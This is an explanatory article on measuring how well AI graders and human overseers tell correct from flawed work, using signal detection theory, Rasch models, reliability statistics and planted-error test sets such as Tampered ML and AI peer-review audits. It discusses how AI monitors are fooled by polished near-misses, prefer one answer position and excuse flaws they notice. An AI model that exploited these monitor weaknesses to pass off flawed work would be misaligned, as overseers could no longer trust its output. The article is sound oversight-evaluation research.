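Some AI graders pass or fail a single answer, while others see a correct and a wrong answer side by side and choose the better one. Their percent-correct scores aren't comparable, even when the graders are equally good at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

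When the overseer judges a single answer using a threshold midway between the two means, each mean is d′/2 from the threshold, so the share of correct verdicts is Φ(d′/2). When the overseer compares two answers, they pick the one with the higher x. The difference between the two values of x has a mean of d′ and, because independent variances add, a standard deviation of √2. The share of correct choices is therefore Φ(d′/√2), which equals the AUC.

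| d′ | One answer, threshold at midpoint | Two answers side by side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% |

A grader that picks the better of two answers 76% of the time is no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than a grader that gives the right verdict on 69% of single answers. The gap between these percentages is wider if the single-answer grader sets its threshold for accepting answers too high or too low.

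This conversion assumes that an answer makes the same impression alone as it does next to another. But a second answer can show the overseer where to look, as when 10 and √10 appear together. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how well three small language models discriminated on trivia questions, using both the probability each model assigned to its own free answers and its choices among four options. The multiple-choice figure was higher by about 1.9 on average, a large gap on a scale where 2 is already good. The distractors matched the right answer in topic and length but weren't the models' own mistakes, so they may have been easier to rule out.

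Side-by-side tests also remove the threshold only if the overseer doesn't prefer one position, and AI graders often do. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) proposes testing for this by showing a grader two identical inputs and counting how often it fails to call a tie. Showing every pair in both orders helps cancel a fixed preference.

### Perfect scores and unequal spreads

The formula for d′ fails when an overseer accepts none of the wrong answers or all of the correct ones, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. The most common correction replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of answers used to calculate that rate. The log-linear correction instead adds 0.5 to the number of answers accepted and 1 to the total number of answers, separately for correct and wrong answers. Its advocates apply it even when neither rate is 0 or 1. Stanislaw and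 Todorov cite evidence that the log-linear correction may work better.

Suppose an overseer accepts 17 of 20 correct answers and none of 20 wrong ones. The log-linear correction gives a d′ of 2.9. If the test had contained 200 wrong answers and the overseer had still accepted none, d′ would be 3.8. The corrected d′ therefore depends largely on how many wrong answers the test contained. Wixted advises fixing the test when many participants get extreme rates, since it was probably too easy or too short. In a test of overseers, that often means the wrong answers were too obvious.

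Unequal spreads are harder to notice. Suppose wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as before, but correct answers have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The usual formula gives a d′ of 1.33 when the threshold is at 0, 1.67 when it is at 1 and 2.00 when it is at 2. Nothing about the overseer's ability has changed, yet the stricter thresholds make it look more skilled. A better measure in this case is

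dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

where s is the standard deviation for wrong answers divided by the one for correct answers. Here it is 1.57 at all three thresholds. Estimating s takes at least two points on the ROC curve, so researchers need ratings as well as verdicts. After they convert both axes with z, the curve becomes a straight line with slope s.

Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions tested, some as low as 0.52, so the spread was always wider for correct answers. However, dₐ and AUC ranked two models differently at the same setting. One model had a dₐ of 1.97 and an AUC of 0.71, while the other had a dₐ of 1.39 and an AUC of 0.77. If the distributions were normal, the model with the higher dₐ would also have the higher AUC. Cacioli advises caution about the first model's dₐ, which changed considerably with how the data were grouped, so the AUC is probably more reliable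 here.

When overseers judge AI work, the spread of perceived correctness may well differ between correct and wrong answers. A test that mixes obvious errors with near-misses will widen the spread for wrong answers and may even give it two peaks, one far below the correct answers and one close to them. Calculating discrimination separately for obvious errors and near-misses is then more informative.

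### Whether confidence carries information

Researchers use meta-d′ to measure whether an overseer is more confident in its right verdicts than in its wrong ones. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) explains it as the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed link between confidence and correctness. Dividing meta-d′ by the overseer's actual d′ gives the M-ratio. A ratio of 1 means that confidence carries as much information as expected given the overseer's discrimination, while 0.5 means that much of that information has been lost.

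If two overseers both have a d′ of 1.5, but one has an M-ratio of 1 and the other 0.3, sending low-confidence verdicts to an expert will catch more of the first overseer's mistakes. M-ratio requires accept-or-reject verdicts or something similar, and *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) notes that it is undefined for open-ended questions. That study also withdrew an earlier finding that less accurate models had more informative confidence, because the program that marked the answers was biased by their length.

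### The Rasch model and rater severity

Signal detection theory, in its basic form, treats all the wrong answers in a test as interchangeable. Test theory gives each item its own difficulty. In the Rasch model, a person with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The model can also be written as logit P = θ − b, where P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and logit P = ln(P/(1 − P)). A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises that chance to 73%, and two more units raise it to 88%. Because ability and difficulty share one scale, the model can compare people who took different items, provided enough items or people overlap.

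*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) treats an AI grader as the test-taker and each student response as an item that may be easy or hard to grade. Its model predicts whether a grade will be right but has no term for leniency, so it can't distinguish a grader that wrongly accepts answers from one that wrongly rejects them.

The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, deals with leniency. It comes from tests in which people rate essays or performances, so the mark depends on the rater as well as the work. For a simple pass or fail, it becomes

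logit P(pass) = quality of the work − severity of the rater

with further terms for such things as a demanding criterion. Now the rater's ability is missing. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the standard model assumes all raters are equally consistent. A harsh expert and a harsh guesser would differ only by chance. Generalised versions of the model relax this assumption by giving each rater a consistency of their own.

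### A formula with both skill and leniency

An overseer of AI answers needs a term for skill and a term for leniency. As an illustration, the ideas above combine into

logit P(accept) = λ + y(θ − b)

Here λ is the overseer's leniency, θ is its skill, b is the difficulty of judging the answer, and y is the gold label, coded as +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Leniency raises the chance of acceptance for every answer, while skill raises it for correct answers and lowers it for wrong ones.

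The table shows the acceptance rates for three invented overseers, first on answers of ordinary difficulty and then on hard ones.

| Overseer | Correct, b = 0 | Wrong, b = 0 | Correct, b = 1.5 | Wrong, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and neutral (θ = 2, λ = 0) | 88% | 12% | 62% | 38% |
| Skilled and lenient (θ = 2, λ = 1.5) | 97% | 38% | 88% | 73% |
| Less skilled and neutral (θ = 1, λ = 0) | 73% | 27% | 38% | 62% |

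On answers of ordinary difficulty, the skilled, lenient overseer accepts more wrong answers than the less skilled one. Someone who looked only at false acceptances would judge the less skilled overseer to be better.

For answers of a given difficulty, logit(H) − logit(F) equals 2(θ − b), which corresponds to d′, while −λ corresponds to c. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when language models decide to act, similarly links d′ to the slope of a model's curve of "yes" responses and c to the point where the curve crosses over. The illustrative formula belongs to a family of regression models. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for using such models instead of separate calculations for each participant.

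If every answer in a test is wrong, the acceptance rate depends only on λ − θ + b, so the test can't distinguish an overseer with a skill of 2 and a leniency of 1 from one with a skill of 1 and a leniency of 0. Wixted calls testing only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake.

The less skilled overseer's results on hard answers are questionable, because the formula predicts that when b is larger than θ, the overseer accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. That could happen with a polished near-miss and a clumsy but correct answer. But an overseer who can't follow the material should be guessing, which would make the two rates equal. Replacing θ − b with exp(θ − b) brings the rates together as difficulty rises, because the term shrinks toward zero and never becomes negative. Which version fits better has to be tested on data. The choice matters a great deal once tasks exceed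 an overseer's expertise, since being misled is worse than guessing.

In both versions, more skilled overseers accept a wrong answer less often, so an item with a suspect gold label, like near-miss C earlier, will fit the model badly. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the many-facet model to AI evaluation, recommends treating poor fit as information about the items or raters rather than adjusting the model until it fits.

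### Which cases people and AI graders find hard

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used the many-facet model to ask whether AI graders struggle with the same cases as people. Their data came from SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Cong and colleagues had 17 openly available models do the same. They then fitted the model to the human and AI ratings separately:

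log [P(rating c + 1) / P(rating c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

where θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the severity of the criterion and τ the difficulty of moving up from rating c to the next.

The fitted model predicts a rating for each combination of rater, summary and criterion. The researchers averaged the absolute gaps between predicted and actual ratings for each summary on each criterion, and called the result residual hardness. It is high when ratings are far from what would be expected given the raters' usual severity and the summary's overall quality.

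People and AI graders agreed moderately on quality, with a correlation of 0.37, but barely on hardness, with a correlation of 0.15. Weak graders did not fully explain the disagreement. When Cong and colleagues kept only the three human experts and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was still only 0.09 for hardness.

Noise probably accounts for part of this difference. A summary's quality estimate draws on ratings for all four criteria, while its hardness on one criterion draws on only three experts' ratings, and noisy measurements correlate weakly even when the things they measure are closely related. When the researchers averaged hardness over the four criteria, using all the raters, the correlation rose to 0.28. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that residual hardness also isn't the same as Rasch difficulty, because it can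 reflect disagreement between raters or faults in the model.

The differences between criteria are harder to attribute to noise. With the median hardness within each group as the cutoff, 75% of the consistency ratings were hard for AI graders and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Judging consistency means checking each claim against the article, which is close to what an overseer does with a near-miss. So near-misses that researchers select because they fool people may not fool AI graders, and each kind of overseer needs its own trial. The models in the study were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and much stronger ones may show a different pattern.

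### Measuring a grader's consistency without gold labels

Gold labels are expensive, so measures of quality that don't need them are attractive. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, test whether an AI grader gives stable ratings when its instructions change in trivial ways. They made three variants of each set of instructions, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They then fitted a graded response model, which gives the probability that a grader using instructions p rates answer j at least k:

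P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk)))

Here θ_j is the quality of the answer as the grader sees it. Each version of the instructions has its own slope α, which measures how sharply ratings respond to quality, and its own cutoffs β between ratings.

Choi and colleagues derive two checks from this model. One is how much the spread of quality within each rating changes from one version of the instructions to another. The other is marginal reliability:

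ρ = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average error variance)

None of the seven models tested on ratings of summaries, dialogues, chatbot responses and images was consistent on every criterion. Image graders had high reliability (0.80 to 0.96) but were very sensitive to wording. More detailed instructions generally made graders less sensitive to wording but did little to improve their reliability.

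Neither check measures whether a grader can tell correct answers from wrong ones. A grader that rates every polished near-miss highly, no matter how its instructions are worded, can pass both. Choi and colleagues compare graders with human ratings only in a later step, and near-misses can fool human raters too.

### Zhu's warning about reliability statistics

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a reliability statistic can be a poor description of the grader. Zhu built 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and each answer contained a random selection of them. Zhu usually replaced a missing claim with a distractor, a sentence with a different claim about the same point, and otherwise left its place empty. Because Zhu controlled which claims went into each answer, the gold labels were certain.

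Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, marked each claim as present or absent. It returned usable verdicts on 180 answers to 13 of the questions. Zhu then calculated the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, which test developers use to check whether the items in a test go together:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × [1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²]

K is the number of claims on the checklist, pⱼ is the share of answers marked as containing claim j, and s² is the variance of the total marks. The coefficient is high when answers that contain one claim tend to contain the others too. The formula has no term for whether a verdict is right.

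KR-20 was 0.522 on the grader's verdicts, which is poor by the usual standards of testing. This low value is not evidence of grader error, because a perfect grader's verdicts would match the gold labels, and KR-20 on those was 0.523.

The near-identical figures are partly a coincidence. The grader got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong, and in a simulation that scattered errors at random at the grader's measured rates, KR-20 fell to 0.47. The real errors were clustered in certain answers and questions, with three of the 13 questions accounting for 46 of the 85 errors, and this clustering pushed the coefficient back up. Repeated mistakes can therefore make a grader look more reliable.

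The design of the test affects KR-20 much more. In another simulation, Zhu held the error rate at 4.7% and changed only how much the answers differed in completeness. KR-20 averaged 0.01 when every claim had an even chance of appearing in every answer, and 0.68 when some answers were nearly complete and others nearly empty. Raising the error rate from 10% to 20% left KR-20 at about 0.45 if the answers also differed more in completeness.

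Only comparison with the gold labels showed that the grader was too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of absent claims and rejected 0.1% of present ones, so 84 of its 85 errors were acceptances. In signal detection terms, d′ is about 4.3 and c is about −0.9, which means the grader discriminated very well but had a threshold well toward acceptance. The d′ estimate is rough because it depends on a single false rejection. A team that knew these rates could make the grader stricter or rewrite the worst checklist items, five of which produced 25 of the errors.

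The 10.4% isn't purely a near-miss rate, because some of the absent claims had no distractor. In one answer about refrigerators, the grader correctly rejected a distractor that reversed the flow of heat, then accepted a claim about an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned. The present claims also appeared word for word, which makes the task much easier than judging a real answer. If all the unusable verdicts counted as errors, the error rate would be 18.3%. The argument about KR-20 still holds, because it follows from the formula.

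Zhu found similar problems with two statistics that look like the accuracy of a pass-or-fail decision. With a pass mark of five claims, the grader's decisions matched the gold labels 92.8% of the time. The dependability index was 0.60 for this grader and 0.54 for an error-free one, while Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.81 and 0.78, respectively. The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not a probability of being right. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether an answer would still pass or fail on a different sample of claims, which is a property of the checklist. Zhu recommends also calculating any such statistic on the gold labels, and reporting false acceptances and false rejections separately. Without gold labels, researchers can vary a grader's instructions, but this shows only how much its verdicts depend on the wording.

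Choi and colleagues do vary the instructions, and Zhu credits them with coming closest to measuring the grader itself. The criticism concerns their cutoff, which treats a marginal reliability above 0.7 as acceptable. They say that a model with low reliability "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge", but reliability also depends on how much the rated answers differ in quality. If the error variance is 0.3 and the variance in quality is 0.9, reliability is 0.75 and the grader passes. If the same grader, with the same error variance, rates a more uniform set with a quality variance of 0.3, reliability is 0.5 and it fails. This is a particular problem for near-misses, because a set of answers that all look nearly right is uniform by design.

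Choi and colleagues' own results support the criticism. All seven models had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether dialogues were understandable, even those that did well on other criteria, which suggests that the problem lay in the dialogues or the two-point scale. When GPT-4o rated how natural the dialogues were, its reliability was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale. Choi and colleagues sensibly suggest adjusting the scale when reliability is low, but that is hard to reconcile with calling low reliability a fundamental limit of the model.

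## Tests built by planting errors

Zhu assembled the answers in the science-question study claim by claim, and so could be certain of the gold labels. Planting errors applies the same idea to real work. Researchers take something sound, such as a published paper or a checked solution, and change one part to make it wrong. They confirm that the change is a real error and that it matters, and they keep the original as a clean twin. They measure an overseer's false-acceptance rate on the flawed versions and false-rejection rate on the clean twins.

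The method saves experts a lot of time, because someone checking the label only has to judge a short edit. The two versions also share a topic, length and style, so an overseer can't use these to tell them apart. The same design works with human overseers such as teachers, and in companies' internal reviews.

### Original and altered experiment designs

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in experiments from leading machine-learning papers. An AI model extracted the details of one experiment and wrote them up as a proposal, typically about 1,050 words long. It then planned a flaw and edited the proposal to introduce it. The median edit changed 2% of the text. In a practice example, the altered design uses the same test data to choose a model's settings and to measure its accuracy, so the measured accuracy will be too high.

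AI checkers then screened each pair. The edit had to depart from what the source paper did, change the experiment someone would actually run, and be detectable from the text alone. The researchers then removed pairs that certain models had already solved, which left 1,858.

Each AI grader saw every pair of designs in both orders and had to pick the sounder one. It got credit for a pair only if it chose the original both times, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Opus 5, a 2026 Anthropic model, got credit for 77.9% of pairs. An older model, Opus 4.6, chose the original in about 66% of single presentations but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. When graders were right in only one order, it was usually the order with the original first. One grader objected to leaving failed cases out of a win rate, then praised the same exclusion when the order was reversed.

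The graders often noticed the planted flaw but excused it. They assumed that a more specific description was more rigorous, or that a common practice must be sound. They did better when told that one design contained a flaw, but overseers don't get that hint in ordinary use.

Ebadian and colleagues also had graders score each design alone, from 0 to 100, and counted how often the original scored higher than its twin. Every grader did worse this way than when choosing side by side, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 5 was still the best at 68.8%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7, compared with at least 1.5 for its side-by-side choices. Both methods compare an original with its twin, so the usual advantage of comparison over single verdicts doesn't explain the gap. Seeing the twin probably shows the grader where to look. Even a d′ of 0.7 may overstate how well an overseer would do in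 practice, since an overseer applies one threshold to proposals on many topics, while this score compares each design only with its own twin.

### Checking that the planted flaw is real

To check the labels, 92 people with graduate-level training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, one person per pair. Reviewers first saw the two designs with the differences highlighted and chose the sounder one without knowing which was the original. They picked the original 59% of the time. They then saw an explanation of the flaw and decided whether it was real and consequential, ruling 166 pairs valid. The sample overrepresented pairs that strong models had failed. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 86% of the whole set is valid, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%.

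In most of the rejected pairs, the reviewers agreed that the method had changed but not that it had become clearly worse. Rejections were much more common among pairs the models found hard. Reviewers accepted only 66% of the flaws where all three of the strongest models tested had failed, compared with 93% where at least two had succeeded. Some of the models' apparent errors are therefore probably due to bad labels. Removing easy items from a test generally carries this risk, because invalid items look hard and so stay in.

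The 86% may be too high. In 73 pairs, the reviewer first preferred the altered design, then accepted the flaw in 46 of them after reading the explanation. They may have missed a real flaw at first, or a confident explanation may have persuaded them. Each pair had only one reviewer, so there is no way to tell which happened.

### Detection without false alarms

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to review them. The first set of errors proved too easy, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting text. One deletion removed the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Here are some of the results, with the total number of comments each system made on the ten papers:

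| System | Planted errors caught | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink, a commercial reviewer | 57 | 305 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial reviewer | 30 | 125 |

Systems that made more comments generally caught more errors. But Litvak had no clean copies for comparison and did not check whether the other comments were correct, so the study measures detection rather than discrimination. Two reviewers could each catch 71% of planted errors while one wrongly objects to 10% of clean papers and the other to 60%. Their d′ values would be 1.8 and 0.3, so the first would be a useful overseer and the second would be close to guessing.

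The same gap affects the result for pooled reviews. Together the systems caught 93 errors, which shows that different systems catch different errors. The eleven systems in the main results also made 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper, though many presumably repeat one another. Pooling reviews increases false alarms as well as catches. If five independent reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of clean papers, 41% of clean papers will draw an objection from at least one of them.

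The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one, Litvak deleted a paper's statement about preregistration (publishing the plan of a study before running it) and its assurance that it reported every measure and exclusion. To notice the deletion, a reviewer has to know what the paper should have contained. The clean twin matters a lot here because a reviewer that asks every author about preregistration would catch the omission, but would also ask about it when given the original paper, which already contains the answer.

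### Clean copies and what a false-positive rate counts

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. Each paper had one clean copy and three flawed ones. Each flawed copy contained a citation error, a numerical error, a mathematical error and a general error such as a contradiction. The flawed copies contained 357 planted errors in all.

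Skepthical, the researchers' own system, caught 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 with long instructions caught 61.3% and 81.1%. Two small models trained on review data caught under 3% in either field. The choice of model made the largest difference. Given the same one-sentence request, three leading models caught between 11.9% and 60.5% of the errors in astrophysics. Instructions also mattered. Claude Code, a coding agent that can run programs, caught 28.8% of the astrophysics errors with the one-sentence request and 61.0% with long instructions.

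The study's "false-positive rate" is the share of a reviewer's comments on clean copies that were false. The share of clean papers that the reviewer would reject is a different measure, the false-rejection rate. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. On the clean machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 made 12 false comments out of 131 with a one-sentence request and 9 out of 69 with long instructions. It made fewer false comments with the long instructions, but the published rate rose from 9.2% to 13.0% because the number of correct comments fell by a larger proportion.

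The published figures therefore can't be turned into a d′, but they do suggest a trade-off. These are GPT-5.5's results in astrophysics:

| Instructions | Planted errors caught | Comments on clean copies that were false |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 60.5% | 8.7% |
| Short list of things to check | 68.9% | 17.1% |
| Long and detailed | 61.3% | 3.4% |

The short list does better on detection, but part of its advantage may come from a lower threshold for objecting rather than a better ability to tell flawed copies from clean ones. A more informative measure would be how often the reviewer names each planted flaw in the flawed copy and how often it raises the same objection to the clean one.

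Real papers also contain errors of their own, so an objection to a clean copy may be right. Zubeldia and colleagues relied mainly on panels of AI judges to assess objections. Deciding whether a review had caught a known planted error was easy, and the judges' votes correlated at 0.90 or more. A researcher who checked 132 of these decisions on one paper, without seeing the panel's verdicts, agreed with the panel on 127. The correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58 when the judges decided whether a general objection to a clean paper was false, and no person checked those decisions. The detection figures are therefore much more reliable than the false-positive figures.

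### Severity labels

Zubeldia and colleagues made each type of error at three levels of severity: subtle, clear and blatant. This ought to show how detection falls as errors get closer to being near-misses. In machine learning, the average detection rates across nine of the reviewers were:

| Error type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
| Numbers | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
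| Mathematics | 54.8% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
| General | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% |

Reviewers caught subtle general errors more often than blatant citation errors, so the labels don't mean the same thing from one row to the next. Zubeldia and colleagues warn about this and calibrated the levels only within each type. Even within the general type, the levels are out of order, because the subtle errors were things like typing mistakes, which are easier to spot than the clear errors, such as a mismatch between a paper's methods and its results.

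The scale combines how visible an error is with how much it matters. Writing "affect" for "effect" is easy to miss and matters little, so accepting a paper with that mistake is hardly a failure of oversight. A near-miss is also hard to see, but it makes the work wrong. Test designers should rate the consequences of each error separately and measure its visibility by how often overseers catch it.

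Difficulty also depends on what the overseer already knows. The three general-purpose models with long instructions caught 16.7% of citation errors in astrophysics and 47.4% in machine learning. The researchers estimate that about a quarter of this difference arose because more of the machine-learning errors could be detected without opening the cited paper. Most of the rest seems to come from the models' greater familiarity with the machine-learning literature. The difference was much smaller for Skepthical, which retrieves and reads the cited papers. It caught 46.7% of the errors in astrophysics and 53.3% in machine learning.

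### Planted and natural errors

A planted error is useful as a stand-in only if overseers respond to it much as they would to a natural one, a mistake that a model makes unprompted. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five sets of correct and flawed reasoning that include several ways of getting errors:

- For 95 questions in mathematics, science and finance, GPT-4 inserted an error into a correct solution and the researchers checked and revised the result.
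- For 191 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 drafted a flawed solution and experts tried to make it subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. They changed most of the drafts.
- For 648 programming problems, half of the solutions contained a bug that GPT-4 had inserted, that test cases confirmed and that GPT-4 then failed to find when asked.
- For 319 medical exam questions, the flawed answers were GPT-4's own mistakes, and clinicians explained what was wrong with them.
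- For questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, models argued for both possible answers, and experts marked each sentence.

The last set is somewhere between planted and natural, since the models had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

When researchers plant an error, they know what they changed, even if they can't be sure the original answer was correct. The medical questions show why this is useful. Two clinicians answered each question, taking a median of 29 minutes, and in 97 of the 319 cases neither reached the official answer. The researchers set those cases aside as unreliable.

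Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones because they tend to contradict the text around them. In one of the astrophysics papers, the planted error changed the number of dwarf galaxies in the abstract from 14 to 140, but a table still listed 14. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the abstract with the table, without knowing any astronomy. A model that had miscounted the galaxies would probably have used the same wrong number throughout. Likewise, a model that makes a sign error early in a calculation carries it through every later line, so the result is wrong but consistent.

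Selection can also make planted errors harder to catch than natural ones. The machine-learning pairs and the programming bugs were both filtered to favour errors that models had missed. A false-acceptance rate measured on planted errors could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in real use. Litvak calls the unknown relation between planted and natural errors the study's most important limitation. Litvak considered giving more weight to types of error that reviewers rarely catch, assuming that more of these survive in published papers. This weighting fails for errors that no system catches, because they would need infinite weight.

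Instead of planting errors, SPOT, a benchmark that Ebadian and colleagues cite, collects them from published corrections and retractions. These errors are natural, but someone had to notice them first, so the hardest ones to notice are probably missing. The most direct way to compare planted and natural errors would be to give the same overseers both kinds on the same subject, along with correct work. FindTheFlaws contains both kinds, but mostly in different subjects, so a difference in scores could come from the subject rather than the type of error.

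### Finding an error and naming it

Knowing where the error is lets researchers check whether an overseer rejected an answer for the right reason. In the published version of the study, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked AI graders both to decide whether an answer was flawed and to identify the flaw. On science solutions, GPT-4o was about as good as some stronger models at the first task but worse at the second. The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best grader identified the flaw in these 40% of the time, compared with a human baseline of 26%. Low agreement among the experts suggests that some cases had no single right description of the flaw.

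For plain verdicts, Recchia and colleagues report F1, which combines the share of accepted solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that the grader accepts. On the science questions, half of the solutions were correct, so a grader that accepted everything would score 0.67. The best grader scored 0.80, only 0.13 higher.

### Flaws written by a model and cues left by editing

AI models wrote most of the flaws in these studies, and the choice of model can affect the test. Opus 4.6 planned and wrote the flaws in Tampered ML and did most of the checks on them, yet it was one of the less reliable graders. Evidently, a model that can write a flaw won't always recognise it later. The larger risk is that the planted flaws are limited to kinds the model can come up with, and that a checker from the same family makes the same mistakes when approving them. Zubeldia and colleagues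 used a Claude model to plant errors in astrophysics and a Gemini model in machine learning. Their automatic check confirmed that each edit changed the text and that the paper still compiled, but not that the change made the paper wrong.

Editing can also leave traces. An inserted sentence may be smoother, vaguer or more detailed than its surroundings, and an overseer could learn to object to that style. In Tampered ML, graders instead seem to have preferred the altered version because it looked more specific. In either case, the score partly reflects a reaction to style. Researchers can reduce the problem by making a harmless edit to the clean version as well. The practice item for the human reviewers in Tampered ML similarly included a rewording about "established best practices" that changed nothing in the method. Researchers can also show people or models the two edited passages without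 the rest of the work and ask which contains the planted flaw. If they do much better than chance without the context they should need, the edits themselves are probably revealing the flaw.

### Near-misses made for a different overseer

Researchers often choose near-misses by trying them on whichever overseers are available, usually AI models. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, offer some evidence on whether near-misses chosen this way also work on people. They gave 18 openly available models 1,053 multiple-choice questions from American school tests and Cambridge English exams, and compared the probability each model gave to each option with the share of students who chose it. Large models were far more certain than students as a group, so the researchers first adjusted the models' confidence to match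 the students' as closely as possible.

They then compared the models with a simple formula that gave the correct answer the same fixed probability on every question and divided the rest equally among the distractors. Only a few very large models did significantly better than the formula, and only on the easiest set of Cambridge questions. The models could usually find the right answer but could not predict which wrong answers would attract students. The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Models may therefore have no particular tendency to choose a distractor that easily passes the 5% rule with students.

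The study is limited as evidence about oversight because the models chose among options rather than judging one answer, and newer models may behave differently. But it fits Cong and colleagues' finding that the summaries people find hard to rate are mostly different from the ones AI graders find hard.

Tampered ML provides a more direct comparison, but the evidence is weak. Human reviewers picked the original in 66% of the pairs that all three strong models had solved and in 51% of the pairs that all three had failed. Humans and models may find the same pairs hard, but the second group also contained more invalid flaws, where neither design was clearly better. The difference could also be chance, since the groups had only 41 and 79 pairs.

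AI reviewers also differ from one another in which errors they catch. In the astrophysics papers, the correlation between the errors caught by Skepthical and those caught by Claude Code with long instructions was only 0.27. For errors in citations and numbers, the correlation was about 0.04, although each system was the best of all at catching one of these two kinds. So models that resemble one another on school questions can miss different errors when they have different tools and procedures.

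A model's own mistakes may seem the natural source of near-misses for that model. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by asking how English-language writers between 1831 and 1930 would have answered questions, with distractors taken from sources with a different viewpoint. One question is about how an Indian nationalist historian in 1922 would have described the British politician Thomas Macaulay's part in bringing Western education to India. The historian credited Indians, while a distractor from an 1882 British government report credits Macaulay. Choosing correctly requires knowing who would have held which view.

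Underwood and colleagues also let models write their own answers, then offered each model its low-scoring answers as distractors. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before responding, could usually tell that these were weak. So a model acting as a grader may reject an answer it wrote itself, at least when a better answer is beside it. It might still accept the same answer shown alone, since Tampered ML suggests that answers are harder to judge that way.

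### A checklist for a sound test set

- Start from work that an expert has checked. If the original may have other faults, ask only whether the altered version is worse, and don't count every objection to the original as a false alarm.
- Have at least two qualified people judge each flaw, first without being told where it is and then with the explanation. Recheck any flaw that strong overseers often miss, especially after filtering out easy items.
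- Make a harmless edit to each clean twin, and test whether the edited passages alone give away the flaw.
- Use several models or people to write the flaws, and report results separately for graders related to the models that wrote them.
- Have overseers judge the two versions separately if they will judge single answers in practice. A person should see only one version of each pair, since they may remember the other.
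- For each flaw, record whether the overseer names it in the flawed version and whether they raise the same objection to the clean one.
- Rate how much each error matters, and measure how hard it is to see with the kind of overseer the test is for. Report omissions separately.
- Include natural errors from the generator that the overseer will be judging, on the same subjects as the planted ones.
- Use enough items. If an overseer accepts 30 of 100 flawed answers, the 95% interval for its false-acceptance rate runs from about 21% to 39%, and it will usually be wider if many of the errors come from the same few papers.

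## Experiments with human overseers

Most of the planted-error studies tested AI graders, which can judge thousands of answers in a day. People take longer and cost more, so experiments on human overseers use fewer answers. Researchers also choose how much time the overseers get, how much they know about the subject and how many of the answers are wrong, and each choice affects the overseers' error rates.

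### Judging an answer by its explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how well people can tell from a model's explanation whether its answer is right. They recruited 301 people in the United States through the recruitment site Prolific. Each person read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level. Others saw trivia questions and were told not to look up the answers. The gold labels came from existing answer keys. Participants in the multiple-choice version were paid for about a minute per question.

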